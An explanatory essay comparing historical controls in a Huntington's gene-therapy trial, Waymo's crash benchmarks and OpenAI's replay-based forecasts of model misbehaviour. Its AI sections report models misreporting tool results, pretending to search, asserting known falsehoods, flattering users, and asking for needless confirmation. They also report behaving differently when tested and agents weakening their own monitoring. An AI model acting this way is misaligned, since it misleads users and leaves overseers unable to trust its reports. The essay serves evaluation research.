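AMT-130, uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, falls between these two cases. Huntington's is an inherited brain disorder that gradually takes away movement, thinking and independence. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 into the brain once, and it is designed to permanently lower production of the protein thought to cause the damage. Some early participants had sham surgery instead, but many became eligible for AMT-130 after a year, so uniQure relies for longer comparisons on Enroll-HD, a large study that follows people with Huntington's without giving them an experimental drug.

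The company used propensity scores to match trial patients with Enroll-HD participants who had similar recorded characteristics. The trial's main outcome, the cUHDRS, combines measures of movement, thinking and daily function, and falls as the disease progresses. In September 2025 the company reported that 12 high-dose patients declined 75% less than matched controls over three years.

The FDA changed its position on this evidence more than once. uniQure said the agency had agreed in late 2024 that a comparison with an external control could be the main basis for an application, then announced in November 2025 that the agency no longer agreed. HDBuzz, a Huntington's research news site written by scientists, reports in *AMT-130 at Four Years* that in March 2026 the FDA still appeared to have changed its view of the trial's design and measures. In June the FDA accepted the three-year results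 as the main basis for an application, which Boggs called "another about-face" in *Flexibility restored*. The June decision concerned the same 12 high-dose patients as the results of September 2025, so new three-year data do not explain the change.

The company applied for approval in the United States and the United Kingdom in September 2026. Later that month uniQure (2026) published new results, which were not part of the US application. They include three more patients at 36 months and the first comparison at 48 months, using updated Enroll-HD data.

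| Time and controls | High-dose patients | Change in cUHDRS, treated | Change in cUHDRS, controls | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, earlier controls | 12 | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
| 36 months, updated controls | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 48 months, updated controls | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |
| 48 months, earlier controls | 12 | −0.90 | about −1.9 | 53.5% | 0.041 |

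The slowing is the percentage by which the treated patients' decline was smaller than the controls'. The last control figure is the decline implied by a slowing of 53.5%.

At 48 months, the result for the same treated patients was statistically significant with the earlier controls but not with the updated ones. The two estimates are closer than one would expect from their p-values. The updated comparison gives a benefit of 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.7, which includes the benefit of about 1 point found with the earlier controls. The interval is wide mainly because there are only 12 treated patients, and having 1,337 matched controls cannot make up for this.

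The company attributes the weaker result to missing data. By 48 months, 53% of the data for the updated controls were missing, and the company found that people who left the registry study had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. In a hypothetical group of 100 controls, half decline by 1 point and half by 3, so the average decline is 2 points. If 13 of the slower group and 40 of the faster group drop out, the average decline among those who remain is about 1.4 points. The controls then seem to decline more slowly than they really did, which makes the drug look less effective.

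The registry figures fit this explanation. The updated controls lost an average of 0.46 points a year over the first three years but only 0.22 in the fourth. Victor Sung, a neurologist quoted in the company's announcement, said such a slowdown is not typical of Huntington's disease, in which decline tends to accelerate.

But missing data in the updated controls cannot explain the whole change. Even with the earlier controls, the estimated slowing fell from 75% at three years to 53.5% at four. The treated patients lost about 0.5 points in the fourth year, more than in the first three years combined. The drug's effect may be fading, or the three-year result may have been partly luck. The treated patients' advantage was steadier on Total Functional Capacity, a score for everyday abilities such as work and self-care. Compared with the updated controls, it was 0.55 points at three years and 0.57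 at four.

The company returned to the earlier controls only after seeing the 48-month result, and it describes that analysis as post hoc. The FDA advises choosing controls in advance so that such choices don't decide whether a result is significant. The missing data are also a reason to distrust the whole control group. The MHRA warned in its 2025 draft that extensive missing data can make an external control unusable.

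The three-year result, a benefit of 1.12 points in 15 patients, is stronger, but a bias of about 0.34 points would still make it nonsignificant. Just updating the registry changed the controls' average decline by 0.13 points at three years and by about 0.3 at four. Expectations could add to the bias, because the treated patients had undergone brain surgery hoping to improve and the registry participants had not.

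Comparing the two doses avoids part of this problem, since both groups had the surgery and the drug. After four years, 12 low-dose patients had declined by 1.94 points and 12 high-dose patients by 0.91. The company considers this consistent with a real, dose-dependent effect, but it gave the doses to successive groups of patients instead of assigning them at random. If individual results vary as much as the 48-month p-value implies, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven.

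HDBuzz found the four-year results positive overall but advised caution about the 44% figure because so few people had been followed for that long. It considered the consistency of the evidence as a whole more important than any single number. In a November article, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, it also warned that differences between the treated patients and the Enroll-HD participants could influence the results.

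The FDA accepted the application for AMT-130 for review in November 2026 and set a target date of 1 May 2027 for its decision. Acceptance means only that the review can begin. The agency has tentatively planned a meeting of outside advisers, and it could approve the treatment or ask for more information or evidence. The company has applied for accelerated approval, which allows earlier access to promising treatments for serious diseases while further studies test the benefit. It is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, in which about two-thirds will receive AMT-130 and the rest standard care.

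### The case for flexibility

No approved treatment slows Huntington's disease, and patients do not regain the abilities they lose while waiting for one. The confirmatory trial will measure everyday function over three years, and HDBuzz expects screening to begin only at the end of 2026, so full results are unlikely before 2030. By then, many patients who could benefit now may be too ill. A longer trial with sham surgery would also expose control patients to the risks of brain surgery with no prospect of benefit from the drug.

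Patients can also object to the usual standard of proof. A regulator that wants to minimize the expected harm from its mistakes would require a 97.5% probability that a drug works only if approving a useless drug were 39 times as bad as refusing a good one. Someone with a fatal disease may reasonably reject that ratio. The FDA allows for this argument in its 2026 draft by suggesting that success criteria could reflect the seriousness of the disease, the lack of other treatments and the harm from each kind of error.

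Sponsors also say they need predictable rules. A company may spend years on a trial whose design the agency has accepted, and it cannot randomize patients it has already treated. Jensen (2026) described uniQure's year with US regulators as "unusually turbulent" in *UniQure, after setbacks, seeks FDA approval of Huntington’s gene therapy*. At the EMA workshop, Robert Caroll of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb presented five cases in which external controls had supported claims of efficacy, sped up development or helped where randomization was impractical or unethical. He also called for early discussions with regulators and consistent guidance across countries.

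These are good reasons to accept more uncertainty, but they do not make a biased estimate more accurate. A patient who would accept a 70% chance that a treatment works still needs the 70% to be right, and if the estimate has a hidden bias, the true chance may be much lower. A mistake is also unusually serious for AMT-130, because patients cannot reverse the treatment. Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the nervous system, though all recovered.

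Early approval can also make better evidence harder to collect. Once doctors could offer bone marrow transplants for breast cancer outside trials, many women had little reason to accept randomization. AMT-130's confirmatory trial could face the same difficulty if the FDA approves the treatment in May 2027, because US patients may then be able to get it without risking assignment to standard care.

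## Safety estimates drawn from deployed AI systems

Some developers publish safety estimates based on how their systems behave in use. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by running it on old conversations. Neither estimate comes from a randomized comparison, so both depend on assumptions about what the records leave out.

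### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crash rate with the rate for human drivers in the same counties. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and public estimates of miles driven. No one assigned trips at random to Waymo or to a human, so the human drivers are an external control. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

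| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few events. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 implied by the benchmark. If chance is the only source of error, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, so a large error would have to come from the comparison rather than from chance.

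The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In many of the rear-end crashes, a human driver probably hit the Waymo.

### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo and the police count crashes differently. For most of this period, federal rules required Waymo to report even trivial contact. In 41% of the collisions it reported with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause an injury or substantial damage, and often don't report those. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sources record more reliably. It also limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways,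 where its cars have driven few miles.

Waymo adjusts the human crash benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. A Waymo rate of 3 would equal the human average but be 40% below the adjusted benchmark. Analysts reweight patient registries in the same way, using tumor size instead of location.

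Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of the total. This raises the human rate from a recorded 2.56 per million miles to 3.77. The 32% is a national estimate, and underreporting may vary between cities, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Human drivers probably fail to report some of these crashes too, so those comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

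### Which human driver?

Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its trips to human trips at the same hour. No one knows how many miles people drive while drunk, tired or distracted, either.

Whether drunk driving counts as a confounder depends on the question. If a city wants to know the effect of replacing a random sample of its current driving with Waymo, the comparison should include drunk drivers, because avoiding their mistakes is part of the benefit. If a passenger is choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver, including drunk drivers makes the human alternative look more dangerous than it is.

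Researchers have tried or proposed several stricter comparison groups:

- **Drivers of newer cars.** A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.
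- **Ride-hail drivers.** *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail trips in San Francisco as its benchmark. Over about a million miles, Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of the human drivers. The rate of Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, was much higher.
- **An attentive driver.** Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the road when it tests how its software avoids collisions. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because no one records their mileage.
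- **A careful and competent driver.** Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes this standard, which the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers. Such a driver would also slow down in advance near a chaotic school drop-off, where reacting quickly might not be enough.

Waymo's main claim is hard to overturn because the gap is so large. It would be false only if human drivers making the same trips had an injury crash rate no higher than about 18% of the benchmark for those streets. The corresponding E-value is 10.7. To explain the gap, a single unrecorded cause would have to be nearly 11 times as common in human driving as in Waymo's and also multiply the risk of a crash by nearly 11. Time of day is unlikely to have so strong an effect. If attentive, sober drivers had half the benchmark rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs, though nobody has measured their true rate.

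The estimate is weaker evidence about Waymo's latest software because it pools every version the company has used. If a new version accounted for a tenth of the miles and had twice the injury crash rate of the others, the pooled rate would rise by only 10%, and the overall reduction would barely change. Waymo relies on separate tests, including simulation, to decide whether each new release is safe.

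### Independent checks and disputes

David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. One expert he quoted pointed out that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that comparing airbag deployments gives a similar result. The article conceded that deaths are too rare to judge by. Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million driverless miles, and did not clearly cause either. At the article's calculated rate for human drivers, one involvement per 56 million miles, 2.3 would be expected over that distance.

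The same dispute exposed a common mistake in units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the first rate for humans with the second for Waymo makes Waymo look twice as dangerous as an equally safe human driver.

A more serious objection was that Waymo itself had produced the main analyses. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles. According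 to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

The researchers could have misjudged which crashes to count. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so they would need to have wrongly excluded about 139 to erase the difference. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. But the two analyses share much of their raw data, so their agreement is better evidence that Waymo classified crashes fairly than that the human drivers were comparable.

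The IIHS results varied more by city, with Waymo having 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. For example, if drivers in one city report fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate there looks lower, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller.

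Another 2026 study reached the opposite conclusion, but from too few crashes to support it. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported that the result came from 3 Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes in New York. With counts this small, a ratio of 1.5 has a 95% range from about 0.3 to 5. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reported that in one of the three Waymo crashes, a speeding Tesla had hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

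The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions. The retraction leaves open which drivers robotaxis should be compared with. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that cities should compare them with professional drivers, whom they would replace. Waymo answers that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Another problem is that New York's streets differ from those where Waymo operates.

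### The RAVE checklist

Disputes like these led researchers to write the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, a set of recommended practices for comparing the crash records of automated and human-driven vehicles. One recommendation is to align the two data sources as closely as the available data allow. Waymo describes the checklist as a research consensus that is now being developed into an international standard. Its lead author, John Scanlon, also led the study behind Waymo's human benchmark.

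One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

The RAVE checklist serves a similar purpose to Pocock's conditions for historical controls, but a robotaxi study cannot meet all of those conditions. Pocock wanted both groups to be evaluated by the same methods, whereas Waymo's cars detect crashes with their own sensors and data on human crashes come from police reports. A checklist can expose such differences and limit an analyst's freedom to choose a favorable definition, but it cannot supply the missing mileage data for sober drivers or for driving at night.

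### Replaying conversations at OpenAI

In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, a method that tests a new model on users' conversations with an earlier one. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026. An automatic grader scored each new reply, and after GPT-5.4 was released, the same grader scored its replies to real users.

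The study compares the candidate model with its predecessor on past traffic to forecast whether a behavior will become more common. It then compares the replayed rate with the rate in real use to check the forecast. The predecessor's measured rate also serves as a competing forecast that assumes nothing will change, which is the simplest form of historical control.

The table gives six of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 replies.

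| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
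| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the first change almost exactly. For the last three behaviors, it predicted a drop from the old model's rate, but the rate rose. The largest error was for the last behavior, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was 21 times as common as predicted.

Across three releases, 13 changes in the rate of disallowed content were at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted 7. With only 13 cases, replay's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change this much. Across all 27 changes, replay predicted the direction of 20 and the usual test 16.

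Replay gave better forecasts than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It did best where rates changed substantially, with better forecasts for 8 of the 11 behaviors in that group. For the other nine, the old model's rate was already a good forecast, and replay introduced additional errors.

Williams and colleagues also traced the sources of those errors. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic, where any gap between the replayed and real rates must come from differences in how the model ran or from chance. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's results on the older traffic to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from how the model ran in the test. The largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test had reproduced real conditions perfectly.

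This is an unusually direct measurement of drift, but it covers only a few months and two similar models.

The study used data only from users who allow OpenAI to train on their conversations. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. Users with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat. If the excluded conversations were 30% of the total and had three times the misbehavior rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 60% higher than the measured one. The forecast therefore describes all of OpenAI's traffic only if what led users into the excluded categories is unrelated to misbehavior. Even for the included traffic, the forecast holds only if later requests resemble the earlier ones in ways the grader cannot detect and the saved conversation contains everything that influences the reply.

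Replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use than traditional, handwritten tests are. This is an advantage because models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which would be an unrecorded cause of good results. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real ones, but it recognized at least 98.9% of the traditional tests.

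### Newer tests with agents and public data

The same researchers have started to replay the work of coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model simulates the agent's tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4 judge, given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked this extra information, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. A convincing simulation could still be wrong about the consequences of a rare action, such as deleting a shared file, and a safety estimate is reliable only if the simulated tools respond correctly to such actions.

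Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private logs, so the team also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from recent private data missed the real misbehavior rate by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by 2.44. OpenAI points out that people who volunteered to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that the ways people use AI have since changed. WildChat still predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of comparisons, so outsiders can use it to roughly check a developer's claims.

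### Forecasting rare behavior

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen 50 times a week. Replaying logged conversations can't reliably catch failures this rare, and OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for covering rare but severe risks.

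Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. They estimate the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behavior, which may be tiny but is seldom exactly zero. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the sample.

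For example, suppose the top 1% of requests each have at least a one in 10^6 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the top 0.1% have at least a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 2.7 for the top request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top request in 100,000. The riskiest request in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce the instructions about once in 60 tries, while the riskiest in a sample of 1,000 would do so only about once in 10,000.

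Small risks can also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest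 request would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts estimate an absolute risk without a comparison group, and they assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the sample. Attackers can break this assumption by adapting to the model and sharing what works. If many users copy one trick, a highly successful request could become common, however well the curve fitted earlier requests. The forecast therefore holds only if the unrecorded causes of what users ask, including their intentions and what they have learned from each other, stay the same. The forecasts were also tested only up to about a thousand times the sample size, whereas a chatbot may receive billions of requests.

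Researchers are also trying to produce realistic examples of a rare behavior before release, so that developers know what to look for. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for this task. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples the model until some answers show the behavior and then trains a copy of the model on those answers. This baseline needs genuine examples, which take many samples to find when the behavior is very rare.

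### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

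The offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Standard A/B tests assign users at random, which provides a concurrent control. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and on those measures users seemed to like the update.

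No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger experiment would not have helped. Suppose each version answers 100,000 users, and the new one raises the share of approving ratings from 70% to 72% and the share of answers that endorse a harmful plan from 1% to 3%. The experiment measures the rise in approval precisely and shows that the update caused it. It provides no information about the rise in harmful endorsements, because nobody scored the answers for them. Ten times as many users would only make the company more confident that people liked the new version.

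The ratings were an especially poor test of this update because OpenAI had also used them to train it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training a model to win approval makes approval less reliable evidence of other qualities. Because users were randomized, the conclusion about their ratings did not depend on unrecorded causes. Concluding that the update was safe also required assuming that whatever raised the ratings did not raise unmeasured harm, and that assumption was false.

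OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release checks and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Replay with a sycophancy grader might have caught the problem, but only if someone had anticipated it and built the grader.

### Errors in the log

Safety statistics may omit a problem until someone looks for it. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and Williams and colleagues found only after the release that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it beforehand. Their later audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehavior. Even if the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times in its sample, it can rule out only misbehavior that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI also has models search old conversations for points where a user's mood worsened, then judge whether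 ChatGPT had done something wrong. This can uncover problems that nobody has listed in advance, but not harms that leave the user content, as flattery may.

Late information can also affect Waymo's figures. If the company cannot obtain a police report before it publishes, it marks the crash's severity as unknown. Only about 3 serious crashes are on record, so 3 more would double the rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

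Other robotaxi companies report crashes but not mileage. From the reports it reviewed, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either. Ten crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles but a poor one over 1 million. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging the companies' claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This can show which kinds of crash are relatively common, but the mix would stay the same if a company halved its crashes of every kind. Inferring safety from the mix would require knowing that the overall crash rate had not risen.

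A robotaxi may endanger people without crashing, for example by blocking an ambulance or driving through a police operation. Andrew Hawkins reported in The Verge that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, such as when two other drivers collide while avoiding it. The comparison is fair because police records do not count such vehicles either, but the figures do not cover every harm a robotaxi can cause. Anyone who concludes from them that robotaxis are safer overall is assuming that these other harms have not grown enough to offset the reduction in crashes.

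Graders can introduce a similar error for language models. OpenAI's grader reads the model's written reasoning to decide whether the model knew that a statement was false. Suppose it catches 90% of knowingly false statements in an old model but only 45% in a new one whose written reasoning reveals less. The recorded rate of deception would halve even if both models deceived users equally often. Replay would not correct this, because the same grader scores the replayed answers. The comparison is sound only if the grader is equally likely to catch misbehavior in both models.

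Data-entry errors can also distort these comparisons. Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better than it was compared with assuming no change. They found and corrected the error after seeing the results. Because they had registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance, readers can see what the correction changed.

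A more serious problem is that the company or system being evaluated may be able to alter the record. According to The Argument, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another car had struck, and the company then lied to regulators about it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. An agent that does this may leave a cleaner log than one that behaves well, so an agent's log is evidence of safety only if someone can confirm, by means the agent doesn't control, that the monitoring kept working.

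## How far the clinical caution carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point comparison of historical controls in drug trials with the logs of an earlier AI model. The closest work is statistical. Jin and Syrgkanis combine a confounded log with a small randomized experiment, and Yang and colleagues mention adding old user logs to a randomized test on a marketing platform. Neither paper covers safety claims or drug regulators' experience. The wider debate is about whether AI should go through drug-style trials at all.

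### Proposals for trial-like standards and objections to them

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined FDA oversight as a model for regulating AI. Drug developers carry the burden of proof at a series of approval gates, and the FDA has legal power to see trial results and patient data. DIA Global Forum's *AI in Drug Development* argues that most AI models that influence clinical decisions need prospective randomized trials, and rejects the view that AI changes too fast for them. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 8,532 registered studies of medical AI and found almost no prospective evaluation of generative or semi-autonomous systems.

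*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and others none. They include keeping the model version fixed during the trial and checking whether people in the control group are using AI anyway.

Opponents object mainly to licensing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It adds that startups and university labs, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers and late launches. The US government has taken a similar position. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), the outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licenses.

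Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation assumes a fixed molecule, a known company, trials that the regulator can observe, and harms such as liver damage that doctors have long known how to measure. With AI, anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools may change its risks, and the model may cause harms that nobody has imagined. They think better institutions and tests might solve these problems, and they do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible.

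Even without a licensing requirement, a company has to decide whether last month's logs show that its new version is safe enough to release, and most of these objections do not answer that question.

### Reasons for less caution

Drug sponsors may need years to recruit patients, some of whom will refuse randomization. A chatbot company can randomize its users by changing a setting, and can record the exact probability that each conversation would be assigned to each version of the chatbot. It can also replay stored requests on both versions.

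Mistakes also do less harm when a company can undo them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes canary releases, in which a growing share of users receives the new version and software reverses the release if warning signs appear, such as a rise in data leaks. Medical AI developers sometimes begin with a silent trial, in which the system runs alongside normal care without influencing it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) places silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts in the last phase before a broad release.

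Too much caution can also do harm. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a new version would halve that rate, and users have 500 million conversations a week. Each week of delay in releasing the new version then leads to 2,500 harmful conversations that it would have prevented.

These are good reasons to test and release quickly, but easy randomization weakens the case for relying on old logs. Regulators accept external controls mainly where randomization is not feasible, and a company that can randomize by changing a setting doesn't meet that condition. Jin and Syrgkanis call such experiments costly and disruptive because they override users' choice of model. Overriding that choice is less disruptive when the company is about to replace everyone's default version anyway.

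Being able to reverse a release helps only after someone notices the harm. If the new version doubled the number of harmful conversations instead of halving it, it would add 5,000 of them each week until the company withdrew it. The company also cannot take back model weights it has published, or instructions for a weapon that a user has already obtained.

### Reasons for more caution

Most safety claims for a new model are non-inferiority claims, often about rare harms. The FDA advises against making non-inferiority claims with a purely external control. In the earlier two-model example, a difference in the mix of requests alone hid a doubling of the risk.

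Classifier errors can hide a doubling in the rate of a harm, even in a randomized test. Suppose the old version of a model causes a harm once in 100,000 conversations and the new version causes it twice in 100,000. A classifier catches every case but also wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations per 100,000, so it flags 11 per 100,000 for the old version and 12 for the new. The flagged rate rises by only 9%, so a large enough test would wrongly rule out a doubling. Similarly, patients who forget their tablets make the difference between two drugs look smaller. Here the company can solve the problem by having people check every flagged conversation.

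Models and their users also change quickly. Developers released four frontier models during one 2025 trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that a single trial of a fixed model is increasingly unrealistic and propose trials that allow model updates under continuous monitoring.

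An AI company's logs may be only weeks old, whereas a patient registry can be years old. But Williams and colleagues measured variation within single deployments, so even recent logs can be misleading.

Some users adapt on purpose by looking for a model's weak points and sharing what works. The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, which makes old trials a poor guide to how well a drug works today. Adaptation also limits randomized tests, because in the first weeks after a release attackers know the old version's weaknesses but not yet the new one's. The new version may then look safer than it will be a few months later, so the company should keep some users on the old version for a while.

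Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in deployment. This is a reason to distrust artificial tests and favor evidence from real use, including logs.

Finally, the developer usually chooses both the data and the comparison. Suppose the old version's monthly harm rate varies around 27 per 10,000 conversations with a standard deviation of 3. A company that compares its new version with the old version's worst month of the past six will overstate the control rate by an average of 3.8 per 10,000. Drug sponsors are also tempted to choose a favorable comparison, but the FDA can usually observe their trials. According to Carpenter and Ezell, an AI regulator might see only some of a developer's tests, or might see the original model but not a modified one. Medical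 oversight seems to have gaps too. Carpenter and Ezell note that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

### Pocock's conditions applied to old logs

A company that uses its previous version's logs as a historical control can meet some of Pocock's six conditions more easily than a hospital can:

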